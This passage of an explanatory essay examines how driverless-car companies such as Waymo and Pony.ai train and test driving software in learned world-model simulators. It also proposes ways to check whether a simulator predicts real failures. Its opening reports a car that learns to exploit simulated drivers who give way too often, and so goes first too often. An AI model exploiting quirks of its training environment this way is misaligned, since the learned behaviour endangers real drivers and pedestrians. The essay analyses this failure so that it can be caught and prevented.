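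Suppose that one in 100 real drivers refuses to give way in such a turn, but only one in 1,000 simulated drivers does. Going first is then ten times as dangerous on the road as in the simulator, and a car that learns in the simulator will go first too often. More training makes this worse, because the car gets better at exploiting simulated drivers who give way more often than real ones.

Lou adds that recordings of human traffic can't fully solve this, because they show how people react to each other, and people may react differently to a driverless car. For instance, they may cut in front of it because they expect it to brake. A company has to observe those reactions on the road. The argument is a good one, though it also suits Pony.ai's business, since the company has its own fleet to learn from. Waymo concedes much the same point, writing that "no amount of simulation" can replicate what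 its cars meet when they are fully in charge.

### When the driver and the simulator make the same mistake

Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic derive from the same network, so they may share its errors. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, gives the example of a wet road. If a world model understates the risk of skidding, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast in the wet. If the company then tests the car in the same model, the car will still score well.

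The same could happen with an officer hidden by traffic. If the simulator removes people when they go out of view, a car that stops tracking the officer will have predicted the simulated world correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that when Genie 3 came out in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to move or vanish. A few minutes is long enough for most junctions, provided the simulator keeps track of what is hidden.

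The overlap may be smaller than Waymo's description suggests. The Waymo World Model starts from Genie 3, while Waymo trained the language component in its cars using Gemini. Two networks with different early training are less likely to share every mistake, though both later learn from Waymo's driving data. The separate onboard path checks and rider complaints can also expose errors that don't appear in simulation. Wayve has a similar overlap because its earlier simulator, *GAIA-2* (2025), can take a driving model's internal representations as part of its instructions.

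Lou wants engineers to sort each failure by whether the car perceived the scene wrongly, formed the wrong intention, carried out a good intention badly, or had learned from a wrong model of how others respond. Only the last requires repairing the simulator. Otherwise, he warns, more simulation "may only amplify hidden errors".

### Testing whether a simulator can predict failures

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Testing a model's accuracy on familiar scenes isn't enough. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a robotics paper, found strong correlations between simulated and real results in four tasks. But the tests used starting positions from the range the simulator was trained on, and the robots still scored slightly better in simulation than in reality.

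To test a simulator on rare hazards, a developer could train it without any recordings of floods and then use it to generate flood scenes. The developer would run the driving software on both the generated scenes and the withheld real recordings and compare its plans, as *Beyond the Benchmark* does for ordinary frames. If the software plans to stop at real floodwater but drive through the generated kind, the simulator isn't ready to be used for training on floods.

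Waymo could also test its simulator on failures that have already happened. The software release of August 20, 2025 made its cars more likely to pass stopped school buses. Engineers could run the old and new releases through thousands of simulated school bus stops, using a simulator built only from data collected before that release. A useful simulator would show the new release driving past stopped buses more often. Someone who doesn't know about the fault should choose the scenes, so that hindsight doesn't influence the choice. The scenes should include many kinds in which nothing went wrong, so that the test also catches false alarms.

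The most convincing test of a simulator is to use it to predict failures before they happen. Before releasing new software, the company would give an outside body its estimate of how often the software will fail in each kind of hazard. It would then log every real encounter with those hazards, including those the cars handle well. For example, if the simulator predicts that cars will wrongly enter 2 percent of freeway closures, they should enter about ten of the 500 they encounter.

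The fleet may meet a rarer hazard only once a year, which is too seldom to check the simulator's prediction for that hazard alone. But engineers can check the predictions for many hazards together. Suppose the simulator gives a 5 percent chance of failure in each of 200 different rare encounters. About 10 should end in failure, and anything between 4 and 16 would be consistent with the prediction. Forty failures would show that the simulator is far too optimistic about rare hazards, even though no two encounters were alike.

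The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the simulator. When Rädsch and colleagues gave Sora 2 the same original prompts in October 2025 and April 2026, its physics score fell from about 41 to 16.
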